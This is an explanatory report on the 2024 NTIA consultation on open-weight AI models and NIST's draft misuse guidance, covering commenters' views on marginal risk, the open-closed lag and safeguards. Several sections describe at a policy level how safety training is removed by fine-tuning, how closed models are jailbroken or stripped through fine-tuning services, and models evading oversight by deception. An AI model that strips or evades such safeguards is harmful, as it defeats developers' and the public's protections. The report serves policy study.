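# US Federal Consultations on Open Model Weights: The NTIA Inquiry and the NIST Misuse Guidance

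## Open model weights and the 2023 order that started the consultations

In 2024 and 2025, two agencies of the US Department of Commerce asked the public how to treat powerful AI models that anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked whether the government should restrict the publication of such models, promote it or leave it alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote voluntary guidance for developers on keeping people from using their models to cause harm, and took comments on two drafts. Both efforts began with Executive Order 14110, and neither led to a binding rule. President Joe Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

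### What weights are, and what changes when a developer publishes them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. Model weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. A large language model can be trained on trillions of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that concluded its inquiry.

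The finished weights are an ordinary computer file. At two bytes per number, a model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. Every request reaches the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, filter it or suspend the account behind it. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for download and gives up most of that control.

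Anyone who has the weights can change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so the model runs on smaller hardware, pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and merging combines several models into one. These changes typically take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to keep widening.

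Removing safeguards costs little for the same reason. Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, run it without the filters and share the altered copy. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it with carefully worded prompts or, where the developer offers it, by fine-tuning the model through an API. But the developer of a closed model can screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning or mix safety examples into it. NTIA concluded that these countermeasures do not work reliably on models with published weights.

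People who download a model can also run it privately, on their own computer or a rented one. A hospital or bank may value this highly because it can use the model without sending patient or client records to an outside company. But the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model, so criminals benefit equally from this privacy.

The developer also cannot take the model back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file directly with one another, so no single party can stop the distribution. NTIA did note that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can at least be sent a legal takedown request.

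### Openness as a range

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a scale. In the notice that began its inquiry, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wrote of "gradients" of openness and acknowledged that the word has no agreed definition. A developer may publish a model's weights but withhold the training data, training code or documentation. Outsiders can then run and fine-tune the model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

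Access can also vary by person and over time. Some developers give weights only to researchers they have vetted. In a staged release, a developer releases information and components step by step, leaving weeks, months or sometimes years between steps for problems to appear. Licenses may require downloaders to accept limits on use or redistribution, though NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce. Even the developer of a closed model can publish a model card, a document that sets out the model's technical details, intended uses and test results. The same model can also be available in both open and closed forms, as when a company builds a closed consumer product on an open-weight base model.

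A policy on "open models" has to specify how open a model must be to be covered. Biden's order applied to models whose weights are "widely available." It gave one example, weights posted publicly on the internet, but did not define the term. This left intermediate cases unsettled, such as weights that a developer has shared only with fifty vetted laboratories, any of which could leak them.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

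The order did not cover every model with published weights. It covered "dual-use foundation models," a category that section 3(k) defines. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A model belongs to the category if it fits the whole of this description:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, as opposed to a collection assembled for one task.
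- It "generally uses self-supervision," which means that it learned by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its training data, without people labeling each example.
- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters." Parameters, in this context, are the weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

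The order introduces three examples of such dangers with "such as", so other dangers could count. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

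The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, so a model that is harmless at release may still qualify if modest fine-tuning would make it dangerous. The definition applies even to models with safeguards that try to keep users from the unsafe capabilities. It covers models whether or not their weights are public, and NTIA calls a dual-use foundation model with widely available weights an "open foundation model."

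The size condition, "tens of billions" of parameters, sets no exact minimum. NTIA used 10 billion, while conceding that parameter count may not correspond to performance. The danger condition is even harder to apply. NTIA classed Mixtral 8x7b as a dual-use foundation model, yet wrote in the same report that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than information already on the internet. A strict reading might have left very few models for the consultation to cover, but NTIA read the condition loosely and used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms.

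### What the order required of NTIA and NIST

NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy and manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum. The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information heads the agency, so section 4.6 of the order assigned the work to the Secretary of Commerce "acting through" that official, in consultation with the Secretary of State. The section set a 270-day deadline, which fell on July 26, 2024.

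Within that time NTIA had to consult the private sector, academia, civil society and others on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and then report to the president with policy and regulatory recommendations. Biden required NTIA to ask about the risks when people fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including AI safety research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both. The order's section on these models opens by citing both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" without ranking them, and it gave NTIA no power to restrict a release.

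To weigh those risks, NTIA relied on the concept of marginal risk, which recurs throughout the debate. Marginal risk is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. In its report, NTIA turns this concept into a test with three conditions.

NIST is the department's measurement and standards laboratory. Much of its AI work is voluntary guidance for companies, such as its AI Risk Management Framework. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave it the same 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models," to carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The assignment included guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use models. The two drafts on misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm,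 belong to that part of the assignment. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST after Biden signed the order, wrote the drafts.

Section 4.1(a)(ii) does not mention published weights, and it did not require NIST to consult the public. Published weights were still bound to come up, because guidance for developers who can monitor their users and close accounts will include steps that the publisher of a downloadable file cannot take.

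### Consultation and regulation

A request for comment is a published notice in which an agency asks the public questions. The notice creates no duties, so replying is voluntary. The agency collects the replies in a docket, the public file for the matter. NTIA labeled its notice "Notice, Request for Comment" and said it would use the replies for its report to the president.

A binding rule takes longer to issue. The agency needs authority from a statute, and it usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to the significant ones before issuing a final version. It can then enforce the rule, and affected companies can challenge it in court. Other parts of Biden's order called for such rules. Section 4.2(c), for instance, directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trains a large model that could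 be used for malicious cyber activity.

NIST's guidance was voluntary, but the order tied it to mandatory reporting. Section 4.2(a) directed the department to require reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. The companies would have to report who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii). While the order stood, the guidance could therefore have affected what companies had to disclose, which may have given commenters a reason to read the draft closely.

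### The revocation and the new names

Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among 78 entries. In it, he also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind NIST's guidance and the link to mandatory reporting. It came too late to affect NTIA's report, which was already six months old.

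In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. The new order's cybersecurity provisions aim to increase voluntary government oversight of advanced models without introducing formal licensing.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." A week later, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would remain within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing commercial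 AI systems.

The center changed its name again in the fall of 2026. On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies were to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By late October, the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Both drafts on misuse date from when it was called AISI.

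| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2024 | NTIA publishes its request for comment |
| July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report; NIST releases its first draft on misuse risk |
| January 2025 | NIST releases its second draft |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| June 3, 2025 | Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI |

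## What NTIA asked in February 2024, and who answered

NTIA published its five-page request in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, 2024, and gave the public 30 days, until March 27, to file comments in docket NTIA-2023-0009. Officials told reporters that NTIA had no specific regulatory authority over open-weight models and acknowledged that models developed abroad would be hard to deal with, according to FedScoop's *Commerce opens comments on regulating certain influential AI models*. NTIA still asked about both mandatory and voluntary rules.

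### The nine questions

NTIA asked nine numbered questions with 43 sub-questions, 52 in all.

| No. | Subject | Sub-questions | Examples of what NTIA asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions | 5 | What counts as "widely available"? How far do open models trail closed ones? |
| 2 | Risks compared with closed models | 8 | Could governments or others use published weights to create new security risks? Which risks are the most severe, and which the most likely? |
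| 3 | Benefits compared with closed models | 5 | What do published weights offer for competition, research and national security? |
| 4 | Other components | 0 | Which other parts of a model would change the risks or benefits if developers published them too? |
| 5 | Technical safeguards | 7 | Which tests can help determine the risks of a release? Can anyone regain control of released weights? |
| 6 | Legal and business issues | 4 | Does open-source software offer lessons? Do incompatible licenses cause problems? |
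| 7 | Governance | 11 | What should hosting services and the US government do? Which countries should the US work with? |
| 8 | Planning under change | 3 | Is the computation used in training a good threshold for the long term? |
| 9 | Anything else | 0 | What other issues or technologies matter? |

Many of the sub-questions contain several questions of their own. Question 1(b), on the lag between closed and open models, has four parts. Commenters did not have to answer every question, and most did not. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, largely limited itself to questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), a study of the consultation by a George Washington University professor, identifies Databricks, a data and AI company, as one of the few commenters that answered every question.

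### The questions behind the later disputes

In question 1(c), NTIA asked whether to define wide availability by the number of recipients, and suggested thresholds of 10,000 entities, 1 million entities or open publication. A number would have been easier to apply than the order's undefined phrase. But either number would have excluded weights shared with only fifty vetted laboratories, and the count would have been hard to verify, because a developer can count downloads from its own site but not the copies that people pass on afterward.

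In Question 1(b), NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate how long it takes for an open model to match a closed model "on relevant tasks," and how that period might change. If open models trail by a year or more, officials can test the leading closed models for dangerous capabilities and decide what to do before anyone publishes weights with the same capabilities. They have almost no time to do this if the lag is only a few weeks. NTIA later called this lag the policymaking runway. Open models could catch up quickly at some tasks, such as writing software, and slowly at others, such as designing proteins.

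In question 5(d), NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public, or limit their use, and how much the methods cost and how reliable they are. The question covered both deliberate releases and leaks. If no method works, any restriction has to come before publication, when there is the least evidence of harm.

In question 7(e), NTIA asked whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that fail certain safety standards, and who should write those standards. Hosts are one of the few points of control left after a release, though a developer can bypass them, as Mistral did. Hugging Face and GitHub, whose own duties were at stake, both filed comments.

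In question 8(b), NTIA asked about the threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden's order used to decide which models companies had to report. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total performed in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10^23. That is less than 1 percent of the threshold, yet the model would meet the order's other size condition, "tens of billions of parameters." The threshold also measures only the computation needed to build a model. NTIA observed elsewhere in the request that fine-tuning was requiring less and less computing power, so someone could make an existing model more dangerous with comparatively few operations. In question 8(c), NTIA asked for measures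 of risk that would hold up better over time.

### What the wording took for granted

NTIA asked about open models mainly by comparing them with closed ones. In question 2, it asked how the risks of published weights compare with those of non-public weights, and in one part it extended the comparison to other software and sources of information. NTIA had therefore adopted the marginal-risk approach, in outline, before any comments arrived. This approach suits a decision about whether to treat open models differently, but it uses closed models as the baseline and does not assess how safe those models are. Question 9 was the only obvious place to argue that companies should not build the most capable models at all, open or closed.

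NTIA asked separate questions about risks ("What, if any, are the risks") and benefits ("What are the benefits"), and only the first included "if any." The request's background section has three paragraphs on benefits, including help for small businesses, scientists and people resisting authoritarian governments, followed by one on risks.

That paragraph mentions fake intimate images, mass disinformation and attacks on closed models, but CBRN weapons appear neither there nor in the rest of the request. NTIA quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stopped just before its examples of danger, the first of which is CBRN weapons. The request included several sub-questions on competition, but commenters who worried about biological weapons had to raise the subject themselves.

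NTIA left room for restrictions by asking which measures could "reliably prevent" wide availability and whether particular people or organizations should be denied access. The press release that NTIA (2024) issued on February 21 emphasized danger more than the request did. In it, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that AI in the wrong hands could threaten public safety.

### Who commented

On April 5, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. Aaronson removed duplicates and counted 326. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a summary by a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, gives the total as 362 without explanation, which may be a slip. Aaronson's is the fullest breakdown:

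| Type of commenter | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutions | 25 | 8% |
| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Of the 241 individuals, 81 were anonymous, though some of them gave initials, a first name or a profession. Four individuals wrote from outside the United States.

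These categories do not separate companies that develop models from those that only use them. Some of the names appear in the comments that NTIA quoted and the Open Source Initiative listed. The developers include Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Stability AI. Uber filed as a user of AI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. EleutherAI fits two categories because it is a nonprofit that trains and publishes models. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and several technology trade groups also commented.

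The civil society groups that responded included the Wikimedia Foundation; Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse; and the American Civil Liberties Union, which filed jointly with two other organizations. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton filed together, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote about biological risks.

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy were among the AI safety organizations that commented. Nobody has published a separate count of such groups, but they were probably a small part of the docket, since most would fall under nonprofits or think tanks, which together filed 42 comments.

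NTIA also gathered views outside the docket. It held two public events with policy and technology experts, and it cites a response that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent in May, after the deadline.

### What the comments can and cannot show

A commenter who favored open models used AI to estimate the balance of opinion among the comments. In *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, he describes giving all 332 comments to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and, in smaller batches, to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Both models estimated that about 80 percent of the comments broadly supported open-source AI. His own impression was closer to 70 percent, and he did not check the estimates by hand.

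Even if the figure is right, "broadly supported" includes a range of positions. He reports that many supporters wanted the most advanced models to be closed at first and open later, which is compatible with some restrictions. In a comment that Aaronson quotes, OpenAI told NTIA that it believed in the open-source ecosystem, and also that keeping its weights private had let it reduce risks it discovered after release.

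Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,128 people whose results were very different from the docket's. In it, 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know. However, the survey question described open-source models as ones whose code is public, without mentioning weights, and told respondents that opponents feared biological weapons and propaganda. Many people were probably reacting to arguments they had just read. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat the docket as a sample of public opinion.

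People comment only if they hear about the request and choose to respond. Aaronson found that NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, promoted the review in speeches at two Washington organizations before the deadline. He spoke at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which later drafted a joint letter with Mozilla on the benefits of openness, and at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, six days before comments closed. Aaronson acknowledges that NTIA may have done more outreach that she could not find. The news also spread through interested communities. For example, *NTIA solicits comments on open weight AI models* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

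Counting comments also gives every filing the same weight. The Software & Information Industry Association represents about 375 companies, according to its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024), but its filing counts once, the same as a tweet or artwork sent in by an individual. The Open Source Initiative signed the joint letter and also sent its own. Because most commenters skipped most questions, the total of 332 is a poor guide to how many people held a view on a particular topic, such as hosting services.

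The docket is much better evidence of what particular organizations argued. They commented under their own names and often answered the same numbered questions, so readers can compare their reasons directly. Agreement between opponents can also be informative, but some of it may only reflect the wording of the request. Google and the Future of Life Institute both described openness as a range, for example, but NTIA had already written of "gradients" in its request.

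Comments are weaker evidence about the models themselves. NTIA asked commenters to leave out confidential and proprietary information because it would publish what they sent, so developers could not use the docket to share test results privately. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that NTIA might learn more about the lag between closed and open models by contacting developers directly, but warned that they might be unwilling to answer.

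Aaronson's main complaint is that NTIA did not respond to what it heard, and she compares the process to talking to a brick wall. She is right that NTIA published no breakdown of the commenters or their positions, though the law did not require one because NTIA was not making a rule. But she goes too far in writing that the July 2024 report contains no details about the public response. NTIA wrote that its findings rested "in large part" on the feedback, and the report's endnotes quote about 50 commenters by name, often at length. All but about three of those commenters wrote on behalf of organizations, although individuals filed nearly three-quarters of the comments.

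## NTIA commenters on risk: the baseline, the time lag and safeguards

Commenters' disagreements about policy often began with disagreements about facts. They gave NTIA conflicting accounts of how much risk open models add, how soon they catch up with closed ones, and how much safeguards help once anyone can download the weights. The evidence in March 2024 was thin, so many of the arguments were about what to assume until there was more.

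### A method for estimating marginal risk

The day after NTIA published its request, 25 researchers released a paper that several commenters later cited. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate marginal risk. The method covers only deliberate misuse and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, who would attempt it, and with what resources.
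2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. List the defenses that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues use automated vulnerability detection as an example. Hackers could use an open model to search software for flaws that would let them break in, but they can already do this with other tools, some of them free, such as the hacking toolkit Metasploit. Software companies already look for flaws in their own products and fix them. In early 2024, there was little evidence that open models let hackers do more than their existing tools did, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

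This conclusion depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers exploit them, and on what models could do in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the risk would change as models and defenses improved. A much more capable model would need a new analysis.

The method can also show that open models add risk. NTIA cites the same paper to explain why open models increase the risk of fake intimate images. But Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Different researchers had covered different steps. One group might show that a model gives out dangerous information, and another that libraries hold the same information. Both could be right without showing how much risk the model adds.

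### One concept, different conclusions

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that marginal risk was the right approach, and its endnotes quote about 20 of them on it. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Bommasani helped write, urged NTIA to adopt the marginal risk approach. But the commenters who invoked marginal risk compared open models with different things and drew different conclusions.

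Meta wanted NTIA to compare open models with both older technologies and closed models, to isolate the risks that only open models present. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted debates about the safety of open-source AI to center on marginal risk. GitHub, a code-sharing site, added books and internet searches to the baseline. It concluded that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions."

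The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, also compared large models with smaller ones that carry similar risks, and argued that the spread of smaller models would be much harder, if not impossible, to control. If that is right, a restriction on large models could have all its drawbacks and still leave much of the danger in place.

Microsoft used the concept more cautiously. It recommended assessing the specific features of published weights that create risk and comparing that risk with that of existing systems. It also warned that even after developers take all reasonable precautions, some safeguards will fail and unknown risks will emerge. This is a reason to keep looking for new risks after a first assessment finds little.

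The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) took the position furthest from GitHub's. The center accepted that marginal risk mattered and conceded that language models did not then appear to help much with planning biological attacks, but it wanted the government to plan for a future in which open models could give such help. Databricks, by contrast, argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, so developers should be free to publish even the most advanced ones.

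The commenters' agreement on this concept was less independent than their number suggests. Kapoor and Bommasani's coauthors included employees of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla's AI company. They did not write on behalf of their employers, but several organizations that recommended the concept to NTIA employed people who had just helped develop it. The agreement also left open the most contested question, which was what to do when applying the concept gives no clear answer.

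### Who has to prove what

The Johns Hopkins center discussed the best evidence available on biological weapons, which came from researchers at OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They had compared people who planned a hypothetical attack using a leading language model with people who used only search engines. The people with the models did not do significantly better, so chance could explain the differences. The center also noted that having a competent plan is very different from having the skills and resources to carry it out.

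It gave three reasons why this should not reassure NTIA. Models were improving quickly, and in OpenAI's study the experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher on all five measures of planning, though not significantly. None of the studies had tested models trained specifically on material such as virology papers, or language models combined with specialized biological tools. Practical barriers were probably falling too, because machines could do a growing share of laboratory work and researchers could rent some of the machines remotely.

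The center was right that a small study can miss a real effect. Its use of the OpenAI result is less convincing, because scores from the same participants tend to rise and fall together, so five small improvements are not five independent pieces of evidence. Its strongest point is probably the gap in testing, since a study of general-purpose chatbots cannot show what a model trained on virology data would add.

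Other commenters put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. BSA, a software trade association, wrote that the government should consider specific policies for open models only as it came to understand their marginal risk better. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for an "evidence-based approach" in its *Comments to NTIA on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) and compared the debate with earlier ones over encryption. It argued that restrictions would slow innovation and reduce competition without dealing effectively with the risk.

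The Johns Hopkins center thought waiting for proof could be too dangerous, because a mistake might help someone start a pandemic and a developer cannot recall published weights. It also accepted that openness has significant benefits, and asked for narrow rules aimed at the most serious and best-supported concerns. So even on pandemic risk, the disagreement was partly about how much evidence to require and how early to prepare.

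The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of academics and other experts, wanted federal agencies to assess marginal risk themselves, pay for research on it, and consider it in their purchasing decisions. This would help because a company that profits from a model has little reason to pay for a study that might show the model is dangerous, while outside critics may lack the money or access to do one.

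Later papers have put the burden on developers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would restrict access most for systems that have not yet met safety requirements.

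If critics must prove that a model is dangerous, they may be unable to do so until it is already public. But developers who must prove safety may never be able to publish, because no test can rule out every later modification. The best solution is to test closed models with similar capabilities first, which works only if open models are released late enough for officials to use the results.

### How far open models trail closed ones

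Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives policymakers time to prepare. Commenters' estimates of this lag ranged from six months to a year and a half, and some organizations well placed to judge it would not give a number.

The longest estimate of the current lag came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming public and improving forecasts of when developers might build highly capable AI. Unlearn.AI, which uses AI in clinical trials, and Stability AI, which develops open models, gave shorter estimates. Databricks wrote only that the major open developers were "not far behind" and that the gap might be closing.

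| Commenter | Estimated lag | How it arrived at the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | About 1.5 years | Compared the scores of leading open and closed models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year | Compared how people rated open models and their closed counterparts |
| Stability AI | About 28 months in the past, then 8 to 10 months | Measured the time between particular closed models and the open models that approached, rivaled or exceeded them |

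An analyst can convert a difference in scores into a time lag by finding when a closed model first achieved the best open model's current score. The result depends on the test, because an open model may answer ordinary questions almost as well as a closed one but do much worse on long or difficult tasks. Human ratings may not show such differences if people mostly compare short answers. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that benchmark scores can be too high when test questions have leaked into a model's training data. If this happened more often with open models, the lag would look shorter than it was.

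Stability AI gave the most detailed estimate of the time lag. It counted about 28 months from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. By its count, Meta's Llama 2 rivaled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months, and Falcon-180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, surpassed GPT-3.5 after about ten. Stability AI concluded that the gap was closing.

The starting point makes this trend doubtful. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published its full weights that November, long before GPT-J appeared, so the public had GPT-2 itself after about nine months. With that correction, the three intervals are about nine, eight and ten months, with no clear fall.

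Stability AI's comparisons also left out closed models that no open model had yet matched. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before Llama 2 or Falcon-180B came out, and no open model had clearly matched it when the comment period ended a year later. Counting only the closed models that open models have matched makes the lag look shorter, which may explain part of the difference between Stability AI's estimate and the Center for AI Policy's.

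Unlearn.AI expected the lag to vary by subject. It noted that high-quality open alternatives had appeared relatively quickly for image recognition, where public interest was strong, but might take longer for applications that need specialized knowledge or data. A single average lag could therefore be badly wrong for the tasks that worry officials most.

Meta declined to give a general estimate of the lag, writing that it depended on too many variables, including developers' business models and whether customers downloaded Llama 2 directly or used it through a cloud service. Business models are a good reason for caution, since an open model appears only if a company decides to build and publish one, but how customers access Llama 2 has little to do with when it matched a closed model. Meta's own plans would also be a major factor in the lag. The Johns Hopkins center pointed out that Meta intended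 to spend billions of dollars on models that would match and eventually lead the industry.

EleutherAI thought the lag was hard to predict because open models depend on funding, which "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals." Hugging Face likewise said that timelines vary with cost and a model's usefulness. Researchers can still measure past lags, even if these factors make future ones hard to forecast.

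Some commenters thought the gap might grow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun to sell cheaper and faster versions of their best models. Low cost and speed had traditionally been advantages of open models. If open models become less attractive to customers, developers may have less reason to fund them.

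In specialized biology, open models often did not lag behind closed ones. The Johns Hopkins center wrote that many of the most advanced biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design molecules such as proteins, were already fully open. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a similar observation and added that academic laboratories had developed most of these tools. Officials cannot use closed models as an early warning if the leading models in a field are open from the start.

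Later estimates also vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. Epoch expected the gap to shrink rapidly. Özcan and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading closed models in 2025, while Meta's Llama 4 did worse than expected.

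As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. This rough overall comparison does not give the lag for any particular dangerous task, but it suggests that a year and a half is now too long an estimate for general capabilities. The shift to Chinese developers also makes Meta's business decisions much less useful for predicting the next release than they were in 2024.

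### Whether safeguards survive publication

A dangerous capability could appear in a closed model months before an open model has it, but the open model's developer might still try to block that capability before publishing. Several commenters told NTIA that such safeguards would not stop a determined person. Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that malicious users could remove the built-in safety features of open models. Anthony Barrett, who filed as an individual, considered the relative ease of removing them a risk unique to models with widely available weights.

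The Johns Hopkins center cited researchers who had removed safeguards from a large version of Llama 2 for about $200 in computing. NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4, a different model, at around $100 million. The comparison is loose, but it shows why a safeguard would be much more useful if removing it took an AI developer's resources rather than a hobbyist's.

A user can also add knowledge that the developer never gave the model. The center's benign example was BioMistral, which researchers made by training a small open Mistral model on freely available medical papers. They reported that it outperformed existing open medical models and was competitive with closed ones. Users could add dangerous material in the same way, which limits what a developer can achieve by leaving it out.

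### Evo and the limits of leaving data out

The Johns Hopkins center's main example was Evo, an open biological model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. To limit what Evo could do with dangerous viruses, its developers had left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. This method keeps a model from learning the material in the first place, rather than teaching it to refuse requests about what it has learned.

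The center argued that publishing the weights made this protection temporary, and that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous capabilities is therefore "far from final." It knew of no technical obstacle that would stop someone with the data from doing the missing training at a fraction of the original cost. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses.

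The further training showed that users could extend Evo into an area its developers had left out, but not that the resulting model could help anyone make a dangerous virus. Adeno-associated viruses infect humans but are not known to cause disease, and scientists widely use them to deliver gene therapies. The center itself knew of no published study of how much tools like Evo might help with weapons.

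Evo also exposed a problem with the order's size condition, because it has about 7 billion parameters and a dual-use foundation model must have "tens of billions". The center expected biological tools to grow and wanted its recommendations to cover them anyway. NTIA agreed that sufficiently capable biological tools of any size belonged in the discussion.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has since drawn a similar lesson. Its paper *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites Evo as evidence that users can undo the exclusion of viral data after release. It adds that only a handful of biological design tools, including Evo and its successors, have any such safeguards. Most developers have therefore not taken even the precaution that the Johns Hopkins center considered inadequate.

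### The reply that closed models fail too

Defenders of open models could answer that safeguards on closed models are also unreliable, as jailbreaking shows. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Closed weights may not stay closed either. Microsoft warned NTIA that a foreign government might steal an advanced model, which would leave the developer with no control over that copy.

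The fair comparison is therefore between safeguards on open models and the imperfect protection that closed models have. Toh and Jain accept that closed models share the weakness, but argue that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and irreversible. A closed model's provider can detect an attack on its fine-tuning service and cut off the attacker's access.

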